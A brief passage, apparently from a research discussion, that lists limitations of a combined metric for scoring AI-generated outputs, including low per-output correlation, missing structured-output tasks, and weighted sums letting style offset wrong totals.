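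Even the best correlation is too low to trust the score of a single output. The five tasks also don't include tables, records or calculations. Code suggestions are the closest task, and the combination barely improved on the best existing metric for them. In structured output, a weighted sum can also let high marks for style make up for a wrong total.
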